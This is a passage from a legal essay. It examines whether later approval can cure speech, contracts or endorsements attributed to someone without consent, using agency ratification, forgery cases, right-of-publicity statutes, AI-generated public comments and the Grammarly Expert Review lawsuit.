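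DeMott, the Restatement's reporter, observes in *Ratification* that in the United States third parties rather than principals almost always invoke the doctrine, often to make an employer pay for an employee's wrong. If an editor seeks approval to fix an invented quotation, the main legal effect may therefore be to give the injured party a second person to sue.

Judges have acknowledged that the backdating is artificial. Lord Lindley, an English judge, wrote in 1901 that ratification "rests on a fiction", and that "care must be taken not to treat this fiction as fact". *The Rule in Bolton v. Lambert*, a 1941 article in the Canadian Bar Review, quotes the passage. The fiction serves the doctrine's purpose, which is to decide who owes what to whom, and from what date, but it does not change what happened. If a lawyer asked Amadi under oath whether she had written to the mill on Monday, she would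 have to say no, even though she must pay for the flour.

### The conditions

Amadi can ratify the order in words or by conduct that reasonably shows her consent. Paying the invoice or baking with the flour would probably be enough. In American, English and French law, she doesn't have to tell anyone. Dutch law requires her to tell the third party, here the mill. The Dutch rule is the better model for attributed speech, because readers can't see an approval that stays in the producer's inbox.

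She must also be mentally capable of the decision when she makes it (section 4.04), and she must know the material facts (section 4.06). If Leo says only that he has "sorted out some flour" and she answers "great", she has not ratified a $9,000 order. The exception is a principal who knows that she lacks some of the facts and approves anyway. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, an agent acquires a chandelier without authority. The principal knows that it came out of an old building but approves the deal without inspecting it. If the chandelier turns out to need expensive rewiring, the principal has accepted that risk.

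If Dr Varga gives blanket approval to a chatbot's 10,000 answers after reading twenty, she knows that she hasn't read the rest, so she looks like the principal who did not inspect the chandelier. But DeMott explains that an approval doesn't count as ratification if it doesn't specify which conduct the principal accepts, so "Whatever it has told people is fine by me" might fail. A court would probably want to know whether she had understood what kinds of answer she was accepting.

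Under Section 4.07, Amadi must ratify the whole transaction or none of it. She can't keep the price and drop the delivery date, or keep the deal and disown the means Leo used to get it. If the model had falsely added that the bakery supplies three hospitals, and the mill had given her credit because of that, she would be responsible for the false claim too. Anyone ratifying an AI-written contract should therefore read the sales talk as closely as the terms.

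The two emails are separate acts, so she can accept the order and reject the opinion. She may also want to accept only half the opinion, because she would never buy a Halden oven but has no evidence that it is a fire risk. The doctrine is a poor model here because its all-or-nothing rule exists to protect a counterparty who agreed to the whole deal. The magazine's readers agreed to nothing, and they are better off if she tells them exactly which half she accepts.

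A principal who ratifies normally gives up her claims against the agent too. Section 4.02 makes an exception for someone who ratifies to avoid a loss. If Amadi keeps the flour only because she would otherwise miss a week's orders, she can still claim against Leo. French and Belgian law let a principal ratify while expressly reserving her rights against the agent. This resembles Varga's imagined reply to the editor, in which she agrees with the sentence and tells him never to do it again.

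### Protecting the other side

The power to ratify is valuable. If flour has risen to $1,000 a tonne by Thursday, Amadi can accept Leo's deal and save $1,000. If it has fallen to $800, she can disown the deal, buy elsewhere and also save $1,000. The mill loses out in both cases. DeMott compares this to an option that one side gets for free. Varga would have the same advantage if she could wait to see which invented forecasts came true and adopt only those.

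Section 4.05 limits the advantage. Amadi's approval comes too late if the mill has already withdrawn, if circumstances have changed so much that holding the mill to the deal would be unfair, or if a deadline affecting its rights has passed.

English law is harsher on the other party. In *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), Lambert offered to take a lease, and a director accepted in the company's name without authority. Lambert withdrew on 13 January 1887. Ten days later the board confirmed the acceptance, and the Court of Appeal held Lambert to the agreement. Later judges softened the rule by requiring ratification within a reasonable time. The American rule still seems fairer, because it leaves both sides free until the principal decides.

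None of this helps the magazine's readers. A baker who cancelled his order for a Halden oven on Wednesday, for example, had no deal with Amadi to withdraw from.

### Whether an invented quotation is an agent's act

Leo works for Amadi, so he is an agent whose act she can ratify. The language model is not, since a machine or computer program cannot be an agent even when it serves as an intermediary, according to Kleinberger's agency-law textbook (2011). If Amadi had set the model to send emails without anyone in between, a court would more likely treat the order as her own act, carried out with a tool she chose.

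Section 4.03 limits ratification to acts by someone who "acted or purported to act as an agent on the person's behalf". *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, shows why this limit matters. In December 2011 a marketing firm called AC Referral sent Flemming Kristensen an unwanted text message offering loans of up to $5,000. Another firm, Click Media, paid AC Referral for leads, which then passed through a lead-trading company called LeadPile to three payday lenders. Kristensen argued that Click Media, LeadPile and the lenders had all ratified the illegal texts by accepting the leads without looking into how AC Referral got them.

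The court rejected the claim against LeadPile and the lenders because AC Referral had never dealt with them and had not heard of them before the lawsuit. AC Referral was not their agent and did not pretend to be, so they had nothing to ratify, whatever benefit they received. AC Referral was Click Media's agent, but the claim against Click Media also failed because Kristensen produced no evidence that Click Media knew the texts were illegal or knew of anything that should have made it investigate.

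The hospital newsletter editor's relationship with Varga is closer to AC Referral's with the lenders than to Leo's with Amadi. He worked for the newsletter, not for Varga, and he reported that she had spoken but never claimed to speak for her. So on the ordinary reading of section 4.03, Varga can't ratify the quotation. She can agree with it, adopt it or promise not to sue, but these acts don't have the same effects as ratification.

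The editor did not purport to exercise Varga's authority merely by attributing words to her, even though only she can decide what she says. Otherwise every misquotation would be the act of an agent, and a careless reporter would become the representative of everyone he misquoted. The Restatement does let a principal ratify an act by an agent who never mentioned her, as when a buyer conceals whom he is buying for, but the agent must still have been acting for her.

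Larry Speakes, who made up Reagan's remarks at Geneva, is a better candidate for ratification because he really was the president's spokesman. Reagan could have ratified the release of the statement, which would then have counted as official. But Reagan still wouldn't have said those things to Gorbachev. For a chatbot such as Ask Martin, the answer may depend on whether its builders presented it as Seligman's own service or as their simulation of him.

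### Forged signatures

A forger also uses someone's name without claiming to represent them, and English and American law have dealt with forgery differently.

In *Brook v Hook* (1871), a man named Jones forged Hook's signature on a £20 promissory note, a written promise to pay. When Brook, who held the note, discovered the forgery, Hook signed a paper accepting responsibility for the note, which would have spared Jones a prosecution. Brook later sued Hook for the money and lost. Most of the judges objected to a bargain that shielded a criminal. They also reasoned that Hook had no agent's act to ratify, because Jones had passed the signature off as Hook's own instead of signing on his behalf. An appeal judge in *Greenwood v Martins Bank Limited*, an English case from the early 1930s, took the same view of forged cheques.

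American judges were more willing to let people ratify forgeries. In *Howard v. Duncan*, a New York case of 1870, the court saw no reason why a person could not adopt a forgery of their signature and accept the civil liability. Section 3-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial dealings that the states have enacted, now allows a person to ratify an unauthorised signature on a cheque or note. According to the official comment, reprinted in the D.C. Code, the rules of ratification apply even though a forger is not an agent.

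Under the comment, ratification doesn't excuse the forger from criminal liability, though a court may consider it when deciding the punishment. It also doesn't by itself end the forger's liability to the person whose name he used, and New York State Senate's *Unauthorized Signatures* contains a similar rule. So under the American rule, Hook could have paid Brook and then pursued Jones for the money.

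The English reasoning fits invented speech better. The holder of a note relies on the signature to know who will pay, so if Hook agrees to pay, Brook gets everything the signature led him to expect. But a quotation also leads readers to believe that the speaker has already said the words, and Varga's adoption of the sentence on Friday can't make that true. Treating her adoption as a new statement is more accurate, and this roughly follows from the English judges' reasoning.

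The American comment is the better guide to what is still unresolved between Varga and the editor. Her willingness to stand by the words doesn't settle whether he should have used her name, just as paying a forged note doesn't excuse the forger.

### Learning of it and doing nothing

In *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, Harris (2024) studied fifteen of the court's decisions and concluded that a principal who knows the material facts can ratify an act by approving it, trying to take advantage of it, or waiting too long to object. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Ratification*, is stricter and requires "a conscious and affirmative decision to approve", made with full knowledge.

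The two can be reconciled because silence counts only where someone would reasonably take it as approval. DeMott gives the example of a principal who has dealt with the same third party through the same agent before, and who knows that the third party will take her silence as acceptance. If Amadi has let Leo's last six flour orders stand without comment, the mill can reasonably assume that she accepts the seventh. Varga has no such history with the newsletter.

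Courts have also bound people who kept quiet while someone else came to harm by relying on them. This principle, called estoppel, stops a person from denying what she has let another believe. Greenwood discovered that his wife had been forging his signature on cheques, and at her request he said nothing to the bank for months. After she died he sued the bank, and the House of Lords held that his silence had deprived the bank of the chance to recover the money from her. The same court had ruled in *Mackenzie v British Linen Co Bank* (1881) that silence after a bank's repeated notices did not make a man liable for a forged bill unless the silence had left the bank worse off. In *Worboys v Carter and another*, reported in *Estates Gazette*, a tenant farmer who never really wanted to give up his tenancy let a buyer believe that a deal made in his name would go through. The buyer sold his own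 farm, and the trial judge found for the buyer.

In these cases, the courts did not have to find that the silent person approved. Greenwood plainly did not like what his wife had done. Silence may sometimes create a duty to make good someone's loss, but that doesn't make it evidence of agreement, so these cases don't support a producer who treats a person's silence as approval.

Suppose the newsletter had invented an offer from Varga, "I will review any ward's rota free of charge," and a ward manager had accepted it. She would owe him nothing under ratification, since the editor wasn't her agent, and in common-law countries a promise for which the other side gives nothing is generally not a contract anyway. But if she saw his reply, knew he was about to cancel a paid consultant because of the offer, and didn't send an email to correct him, he would have a much better claim, at least morally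 and perhaps in court.

Accepting a benefit does not always amount to ratification. If a conference invites Varga to speak after reading the quotation, and she accepts, she has gained from it. But she may deserve the invitation for her thirty years of research, and DeMott notes that someone with an independent claim to a benefit can keep it without ratifying anything. DeMott also describes *Siener v. Zeff*, a Colorado case from 2008, in which a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers, and the appeal court refused to hold that he had clearly ratified the settlement by accepting the fund's payment. Putting the invented quotation on her own website to attract work would be much stronger evidence that Varga had adopted it.

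Under German law, the third party can ask the principal whether she ratifies, and if she doesn't reply within two weeks, the law treats her as having refused. Editors and software companies should also treat silence as refusal.

### Comments filed in residents' names

In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for much of southern California voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules through CiviClick, a company that sells AI help with writing letters to officials. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times report, it is unclear how the campaign used AI. The regulator's staff wrote to some of the supposed senders, roughly 175 according to Planning Magazine. Two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about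 them. Five replies are too few to show how common the problem was, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), published by the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, cites a newspaper's finding that at least ten emails to a San Francisco Bay Area regulator used people's names without consent.

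Form letters can raise the same difficulty without any AI. New Mexico's attorney general examined 17,419 comments on an air permit for a data centre. Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns* that about 60% were copies of one letter in favour. Another 4,700 or so, mostly against, came from 17 internet addresses. One computer sent 22 comments in the names of officials, local governments and organisations, and several of the officials said they had not authorised them.

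Suppose a company files a comment in a resident's name in May, the deadline passes in June, and she discovers the comment in September. This is quite likely, since people can now search a public database, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, for comments sent to the southern California regulator. Suppose she also agrees with the comment. If she had once asked the company to write to officials for her, it may have acted as her agent. If it took her name from a marketing list and wrote as though it were her, it is in the position of the forger.

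Even with an agent, she is probably too late. The closest precedent is the Supreme Court's *Federal Election Commission v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994). Two days before a 90-day deadline, the commission asked the Court to hear a case without the required approval of the Solicitor General, the government's lawyer in that court. He approved the request more than 120 days after the deadline. The Court dismissed the case because a person can ratify an act only while still able to do it, and by then he could not have filed the request himself. Otherwise, it reasoned, he could extend the deadline whenever he liked. The Court acknowledged a New Jersey decision that went the other way.

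The resident could not have filed a new comment in September either. Her case is weaker than the Solicitor General's in one respect, because he approved a filing by a known public body, whereas the regulator could not tell in June which of the 20,000 names belonged to willing people. But a consultation deadline isn't always as rigid as a court's, and an agency that may accept late comments could accept hers. It would have to accept late comments from the other side too. Otherwise, companies could file thousands of names on time and collect the permissions afterwards.

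Whether it matters who sent a comment also depends on how officials use it. If it points out an error in the emissions figures, they can check the figures regardless of who sent it. If they count comments to gauge public feeling, each one is useful only if a real person chose to send it. Her agreement in September is then new evidence of one resident's opinion, but it comes after the vote.

New Mexico's attorney general asked the environment department to set aside the doubtful comments, mark them as unverified and seek a ruling on whether they should count. If the department could not verify them, he advised it to consider reopening the comment period. Reopening it is better for everyone than ratification. A resident who agrees with the letter could send it again herself, one who partly agrees could change it, and one who had never heard of the data centre could do nothing without anyone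 taking her silence for support.

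## Right of publicity and digital replica law

Many American states give people a right of publicity, a legal right to control the commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. The statutes in New York and California require consent before the use. Under agency law, if Ruth Amadi's assistant ordered flour on Tuesday, she could approve the order on Thursday and have it count from Tuesday. She could not do the same if a company had used her name to sell ovens.

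### What the right covers

The right of publicity also protects people who aren't celebrities. Around 1900 a flour company printed a portrait of Abigail Roberson, a young woman from New York State, on about 25,000 posters without asking her. The state's highest court rejected her claim in 1902 because it found no such right in existing law, and the legislature created one the next year. The lawyer Nicholas Schneider (2026), in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, counts more than 30 states with a publicity statute.

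Copyright wouldn't help Dr Varga with the invented quotation attributed to her. It protects what an author has written, and the newsletter's editor used her name but copied nothing she wrote.

Publicity law mostly covers commercial uses. New York's statute applies to uses "for advertising purposes or for the purposes of trade", and courts generally leave news, commentary, satire and creative work outside it. California exempts news, public affairs, sports coverage and political campaigns (Hunton, *California Adds Injunctive Relief to its Right of Publicity Statute*, 2025). Varga would have a strong claim if the hospital had put her sentence on a poster for a private sleep clinic, but she may have none because the editor put it in a news story. Publicity law would protect her better against a company that advertised with her real words than against a news story that quoted words she never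 said.

California's courts also protect work that turns a likeness into something new. In 2001 the state's Supreme Court ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts and lithographs of the Three Stooges. His charcoal drawings were literal likenesses, and the products sold because of the comedians' fame. By contrast, Fenwick's *A Small Character Becomes a Big Win for Creative Freedom in California* describes a case in which the court struck out claims against Netflix over a character who resembled a real drag performer and appeared for less than a minute in one episode. A cartoon of Varga as a sleepless vampire would probably be protected too. An AI system built to sound exactly like her is more like the Stooges drawings, since the producer is trying to add as little as possible. In 2023 a federal judge refused to dismiss a claim against Reface, an AI face-swapping app, according to Knowing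 Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext*.

### Warren Spahn's imaginary conversations

Biographies are normally exempt as well, but a publisher can lose the exemption by inventing too much. In 1958 the firm Julian Messner published a children's biography of Warren Spahn, a pitcher for the Milwaukee Braves. The author had not interviewed Spahn, his family or his team-mates. He worked from press cuttings and made up conversations, thoughts and events, including the award of a medal that Spahn never received.

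The book's portrait of Spahn was flattering, but he sued under New York's statute. The publisher argued that invented dialogue was customary in children's books. Spahn won an injunction and $10,000, and the state's highest court upheld the result in 1966 and again in 1967, after the US Supreme Court had sent the case back. He didn't have to show that the invented passages insulted him. If another player had liked such a book, the publisher would still have lacked his written consent, but only he could have sued over the use of his name.

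New York's courts have since read *Spahn v. Julian Messner* narrowly. In *Messenger v. Gruner + Jahr* (2000), the court that decided *Spahn* kept the exemption for newsworthy articles even where they create a false impression of someone. It confined *Spahn* to works so full of fiction that they no longer serve to inform. One invented sentence in an otherwise accurate newsletter falls well short of that standard, but a whole invented interview might meet it. In 2023 the German magazine *Die Aktuelle* promised readers the first interview with the racing driver Michael Schumacher since his skiing accident, but an AI system had written his answers. German law protects personality rights more broadly than New York law does, and the publisher paid his family €200,000.

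### "First obtained" and "prior"

Section 50 of New York's Civil Rights Law makes it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name for advertising or trade "without having first obtained the written consent of such person". Section 51, set out in New York State Senate's *Action for injunction and for damages* (2024), lets that person sue anyone who does so "without the written consent first obtained". Section 3344 of California's Civil Code imposes liability for knowingly using another person's name on products or in advertising "without that person's prior consent".

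Suppose a mattress company publishes an advert on Wednesday with an invented quote attributed to Varga, and on Friday she emails to say that she is happy with it. The company broke the rule in both states because it had no consent on Wednesday, and her later email doesn't change that. The email can still count as written consent to printing the advert again on Saturday, if she means it that way.

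California doesn't require written consent, so a telephone call on Tuesday would have been enough there. New York courts have treated spoken consent as a reason to reduce damages but not as a defence. Late written approval should have roughly the same effect, because it also shows that the person was willing and a formality was missed. But missing that formality is more serious here than forgetting a signature, because the company had no consent of any kind on Wednesday.

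How much the approval reduces the damages depends on what the damages are for. If Varga claims for distress, "I was delighted" nearly defeats that claim. If she claims the fee that the company should have paid her, her delight doesn't matter, since people who enjoy advertising work still get paid for it. Writing "I'd have done it for nothing" would have hurt that claim more. Section 51 also allows a jury to award exemplary damages, which punish the user, if the use was knowing. Whether it was knowing depends on what the company knew on Wednesday, which nothing she writes on Friday can change.

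She can also lose the claim without approving of anything, because New York normally gives people one year to sue under section 51. Missing that deadline doesn't mean she gave the company permission.

### Releases and backdated licences

A company that has already used someone's name may ask her to sign a release or a retroactive licence. In a release, she promises not to pursue a claim she already has. A retroactive licence is meant to give permission starting from a date before she signed it. In *Davis v. Blige*, a 2007 copyright case, a federal appeals court in New York explained why the difference matters.

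Sharice Davis claimed to have co-written two songs on an album by the singer Mary J. Blige, and sued over their use. During the lawsuit, her alleged co-writer, Bruce Chambliss, transferred his share of the songs to Blige's brother, retroactive to the day they were written. A co-owner of a song may use it and let others use it. If the backdating worked, Blige's side would have been entitled to use the songs all along, and Davis's claim would fail.

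The court refused to allow backdating because Chambliss could give up his own claims but couldn't sign away one that Davis already had. The judges also thought backdating would leave people unsure whether a use was lawful when it happened, and would encourage them to infringe first and buy permission later. Gunderson objects to subsequent consent for a similar reason.

*Davis* doesn't bind a court deciding a publicity claim, but its reasoning carries over easily, and the words "first obtained" strengthen the argument. The mattress company might still get Varga to sign a licence dated from Wednesday. This would probably work as a release between the two of them, because she could hardly sue over something she had agreed to treat as permitted. It would have no effect on anyone else, so if the advert had attributed the line to Varga and a cardiologist jointly, the cardiologist could still sue.

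A friendly email isn't necessarily a release. Someone who writes "I don't mind" may not know that she has a legal claim, let alone intend to give it up. A careful company would send her a short document that identifies the advert, the dates and the claims she is giving up, and suggest that she get legal advice. Her signature wouldn't show that she agrees with the words attributed to her, since people often settle claims over things they still object to.

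### Grammarly's Expert Review

Grammarly is a writing assistant with 40 million daily users, by its owner's count. In August 2025 it launched a feature for paying customers called Expert Review. The journalist Julia Angwin later sued over it, and *Class Action Complaint* (2026), by her lawyers Peter Romer-Friedman and David Berman, describes how it worked. When a customer uploaded a draft, on-screen messages said the software was "reading your text" and "finding experts to review your piece". Short comments then appeared beside particular passages, each under a real person's name. The comments under Angwin's name included "Lead with personal stake" and "Sharpen the opening". Clicking on one of these brought up a longer suggestion, described as "inspired" by her, and a button to insert an example into the draft.

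The other names included the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the privacy lawyer Julie Brill and Carl Sagan, who died in 1996. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) adds the psychologist Steven Pinker and some lesser-known academics, and reports that none of them appears to have given permission.

In *Grammarly's sloppelganger saga*, Stevie Bonifield (2026) of The Verge describes finding colleagues' names beside a tick icon. The source links were often broken or led to unrelated articles. The side panel included a disclaimer of any affiliation with the experts or endorsement by them.

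Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer and was one of the experts, tried the feature on a colleague's report about a protest. As Newton recounts in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, it used the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, to recommend opening with sensory imagery such as "a chant echoing off glass towers". It used Kara Swisher's name to suggest a digression. Newton has often had blunt editing advice from the real Swisher, and this was nothing like it. Swisher, whom Steven Rosenbaum's book also misquoted, wrote "Also, you suck" at the end of a message that Newton passed to the company's executives.

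Bland advice does limited harm to a reputation, but one suggestion under Angwin's name was dangerous, according to the Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly*. It told the user to add an anecdote about a fictional person. Angwin pointed out that a journalist could lose her career for doing this, or an editor for recommending it.

Wired reported on 4 March 2026 that Grammarly's feature was using the names of dead professors. The Verge's report on its own staff followed within days. By 10 March Grammarly's owner, which had renamed itself Superhuman, had set up an email address where experts could opt out. Engadget's *Grammarly has disabled its tool offering generative-AI feedback credited to real writers* (2026) noted that this could not help the dead, or living people who had not heard about the feature. New York requires consent to be "first obtained", so someone who has never replied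 has not consented, but the opt-out left her name in the product.

On 11 March Superhuman disabled Expert Review, and its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologised. Angwin sued the same day in a federal court in New York. She brought claims under California's section 3344, California's judge-made right of publicity, and New York's sections 50 and 51. In the alternative, she asked for the money Superhuman had made from the names. She is suing on behalf of herself and hundreds of others.

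Mehrotra said that the claims were without merit. In a later interview with The Verge's Nilay Patel, whose name the feature had also used, he argued that the company was only attributing ideas to the people whose published work inspired them, and that it would be hard to draw a line between attribution and using a name. Patel answered, "You just made something up and put my name on it." Mehrotra has a point, since nobody thinks a publisher needs a licence from George Orwell's estate for a writing guide to say that Orwell advised writers to cut unnecessary words. But Orwell did give that advice, and a reader can look it up.

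Calling the advice "inspired by" an expert, with a disclaimer nearby, helps Superhuman more against the charge that it fooled its customers than against the New York claim under Section 51, which depends on whether the company used the name for trade without written consent. A customer who read and understood the disclaimer was still paying for a product with Angwin's name in it. Superhuman's better defence is probably that the feature pointed people to published work, though that defence would be stronger if the links had gone to the right articles.

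Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists John G. Koeltl as the judge and 1:26-cv-02005 as the case number. When Schneider wrote about the case in late March 2026, no court had ruled on the allegations. Anyone relying on it as precedent would need to check the docket for later rulings.

### If some of the experts had approved

Angwin's proposed class consists of people in the United States whose names Expert Review used and who "did not consent to such use". If the feature had used the names of 300 living experts, and forty of them had told Superhuman in April that they were pleased to have been included, it is unclear whether the class would include those forty.

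If "consent" has the same meaning as in the statutes, the class includes the forty, because none of them had consented when the company used their names. They could still opt out, as members of a class that seeks damages can. If the word also covers later approval, they are outside the class, and the court has to find out what each of the 300 thinks now. A judge might then doubt that the experts' claims have enough in common to be tried together. The first reading is better because it fits the statutes and makes membership depend on whether the company had permission, which its own records should show.

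If the forty also sign releases, 260 people remain, which is still plenty for a class action. At California's minimum award of $750 each, the total would fall from $225,000 to $195,000. Both sums are far below the $5 million mentioned in the complaint, but that figure is the threshold for bringing this type of class action in federal court, and Gizmodo's *Grammarly Allegedly ‘Misappropriated’ Names of Journalists, Says Class Action Suit* points out that Angwin has not demanded a specific amount. Most of any large award would have to come from lost fees, exemplary damages or Superhuman's revenue.

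Superhuman could cite the forty experts who would have joined for the exposure to argue that the others might not have commanded much of a fee either. But their willingness to appear for free is poor evidence of what Stephen King would charge.

A company in this position has a reason to collect approvals. Before a court certifies a class, the defendant can usually approach potential members and settle with them individually. Judges can intervene if the approach is misleading. An email that asked "Would you like to stay on our list of experts?" without mentioning the lawsuit would risk such intervention.

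If Angwin came to like the feature, she could settle her own claim, and the lawyers would need someone else to represent the class. Her approval wouldn't bind the other class members. The court order she wants wouldn't harm the forty, because it would stop Superhuman from using names without consent, and they could give written consent right away.

The experts also live in different states. Schneider notes that most courts apply the law of the state where the person named lives, but Angwin's lawyers want California law to apply nationwide because Superhuman built the feature in California. If the court disagrees with Angwin's lawyers, identical late emails from experts in different states may have different effects.

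Asking permission first was practical. Bonifield mentions that a different AI company asked Wes Fenlon, a PC Gamer journalist whose name was in Expert Review, whether it could use his name the same way. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, spent 30 hours recording his thoughts on Thoreau's *Walden* for the company Rebind, whose chatbot draws on the recordings word for word. Mehrotra now says he wants a version of Expert Review in which experts choose to take part.

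### Laws on copied voices and faces

Lawmakers have since written rules for digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated versions of a person's voice or appearance. These rules also tend to require consent beforehand, and some set requirements for that consent.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 was the first state law aimed at AI voice clones. Tennessee already required a person's prior consent before anyone used their name, photograph or likeness commercially. The Act extended that rule to voices and made it unlawful to publish someone's voice or likeness knowing they had not authorised it.

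Summaries of California law appear to conflict on whether section 3344 now covers digital replicas. LegiScan's *CA SB683* (2025) records that the governor approved an amendment to the section on 10 October 2025, and Hunton and Schneider both report that "voice" and "likeness" there now include digital replicas. However, California State Assembly's *SB 683* (2025) describes a bill about court orders, under which a company may have two business days to take the material down. California State Assembly analysts describe wording that would add replicas to section 3344, but it apparently comes from a separate bill, SB 11. According to the bill digest published by CalMatters, the changes proposed in SB 11 would take effect only if that bill also became law. The current text of section 3344 is therefore a more reliable source than a summary of it.

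California requires consent for AI replicas of the dead, with exemptions for some expressive works (AGORA, *California AB 1836*, 2024). New York extended its protection of deceased performers in December 2025.

Both states also make a contract clause unenforceable if it lets a replica do work a living person would otherwise have done in person, doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and was agreed to without a lawyer or union representing that person. If a performer signs "whatever you've done or will do with my voice is fine", her consent to future uses may therefore not bind her.

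The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over digital replicas. An earlier version failed in the previous Congress, and senators reintroduced it in April 2025. Under the 2025 text, a living person's licence is valid only if it is written and signed, describes the intended uses reasonably specifically, and lasts no more than ten years. The Act was still a proposal in March 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

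None of these replica rules would have helped Angwin, because they cover voices and faces, and Expert Review showed her name and some text. Because of this gap, the Authors Guild has asked Congress to add express protection for authors' names. The Danish government's 2025 proposal on deepfakes has the same gap. It would let people stop others from sharing realistic imitations of their appearance or voice without consent.

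Writing in somebody's style without using their name is even less restricted. Newton observes that a chatbot will "edit this the way Casey Newton would" without his permission or any payment to him. The best argument for a writer comes from a 1988 case about singing. Bette Midler had declined to appear in a Ford commercial, so the advertising agency hired another singer to imitate her. Section 3344 didn't apply, because Ford had used someone else's voice, but a federal appeals court held that deliberately imitating a famous and distinctive voice to sell a product violated her rights under California's judge-made law. A novelist with an unmistakable style could try the same argument, and Schneider warns companies about imitating a recognisable writing style even without using the writer's name. The argument would be hopeless for Varga, whose papers read much like other sleep researchers' papers.

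European data protection law comes closer to covering invented text, because a sentence that a company attributes to a named person is information about her whether or not she said it. Companies can sometimes rely on grounds other than consent, and journalism has broad exemptions. But where a company relies on consent, the EU's data protection authorities hold that it must have that consent before it starts using the information. She can withdraw consent at any time, but what the company did before then remains lawful. Later approval, like withdrawal, therefore affects only what the company may do from then on.

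| Law or proposal | Consent it asks for | Invented text under a person's name |
|---|---|---|
| New York, sections 50 and 51 | Written, and obtained first | Covered in advertising and trade |
| California, section 3344 | Prior, but not necessarily written | Covered on products and in advertising |
| Tennessee, with the ELVIS Act | Prior for commercial uses; authorisation for publishing a voice or likeness | Covered in commercial uses |
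| NO FAKES Act, 2025 text | A signed licence that describes the uses | Not covered |
| Danish proposal, 2025 | Consent of the person imitated | Not covered |
| EU data protection law, where a company relies on consent | Specific, informed and given before the use | Covered, with exemptions for journalism |

### Claims that belong to other people

Varga can release the mattress company from her own claims, but some of the people whom the advert affects have claims of their own.

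Suppose the invented line was "I've slept better since I bought a Somnus mattress." Varga has never owned one. She likes the advert, approves it on Friday and has a Somnus delivered on Saturday. The advert was still false on Wednesday, and customers who bought a mattress because of it may have a claim under state consumer protection law. Since 2024 a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned testimonials that misrepresent whether the person used the product. Under the Commission's endorsement guidance, advertisers should also use an expert's endorsement only while they have good reason to believe that she still holds the view. Varga's approval on Friday wouldn't cover the same advert a year later if she had gone back to her old mattress.

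Grammarly's subscribers might have a similar complaint. Someone who paid $12 a month from August to February spent $84. If she subscribed because she thought Stephen King had agreed to help, his later approval wouldn't give her what she thought she was buying. But she would have to overcome the disclaimer, and most people presumably subscribed for the grammar checker.

The clearest claim that Varga can't waive belongs to the hospital managers. If the quotation defames them, the editor harmed them when he printed it, and Varga may become a second defendant if she repeats it. If the rota is dangerous, the editor has a defence whether or not she approved the quotation.

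Publishers can have claims too. If Expert Review had reproduced a page of an author's book, the author might have been delighted, but the publisher might have held the right to object. Chambliss's deal with Blige's brother failed for a similar reason, since Chambliss could transfer only his own rights.

| Claim | Who can bring it | Effect of the named person's later approval |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a name, voice or likeness in advertising or trade | The person named | Permits later uses if it meets the formal rules; may reduce damages for earlier ones; ends the claim only if it amounts to a release or waiver |
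| Defamation of the person misquoted | The person misquoted | She can release it, and her approval is evidence that the words did her little harm |
| A contract that an agent made in her name without authority | The other party | Can bind her from the start, through ratification |
| The offence under New York's section 50 | The state | Does not undo the offence, though it makes a prosecution less likely |
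| Copying from a published work | The copyright owner, often a publisher | None, unless she owns the copyright, and then only as a release |
| Deceptive advertising | Customers and regulators | None for people whom the advert has already misled |
| Defamation of people whom the words accuse | The people accused | None, and she may become liable herself if she repeats the words |
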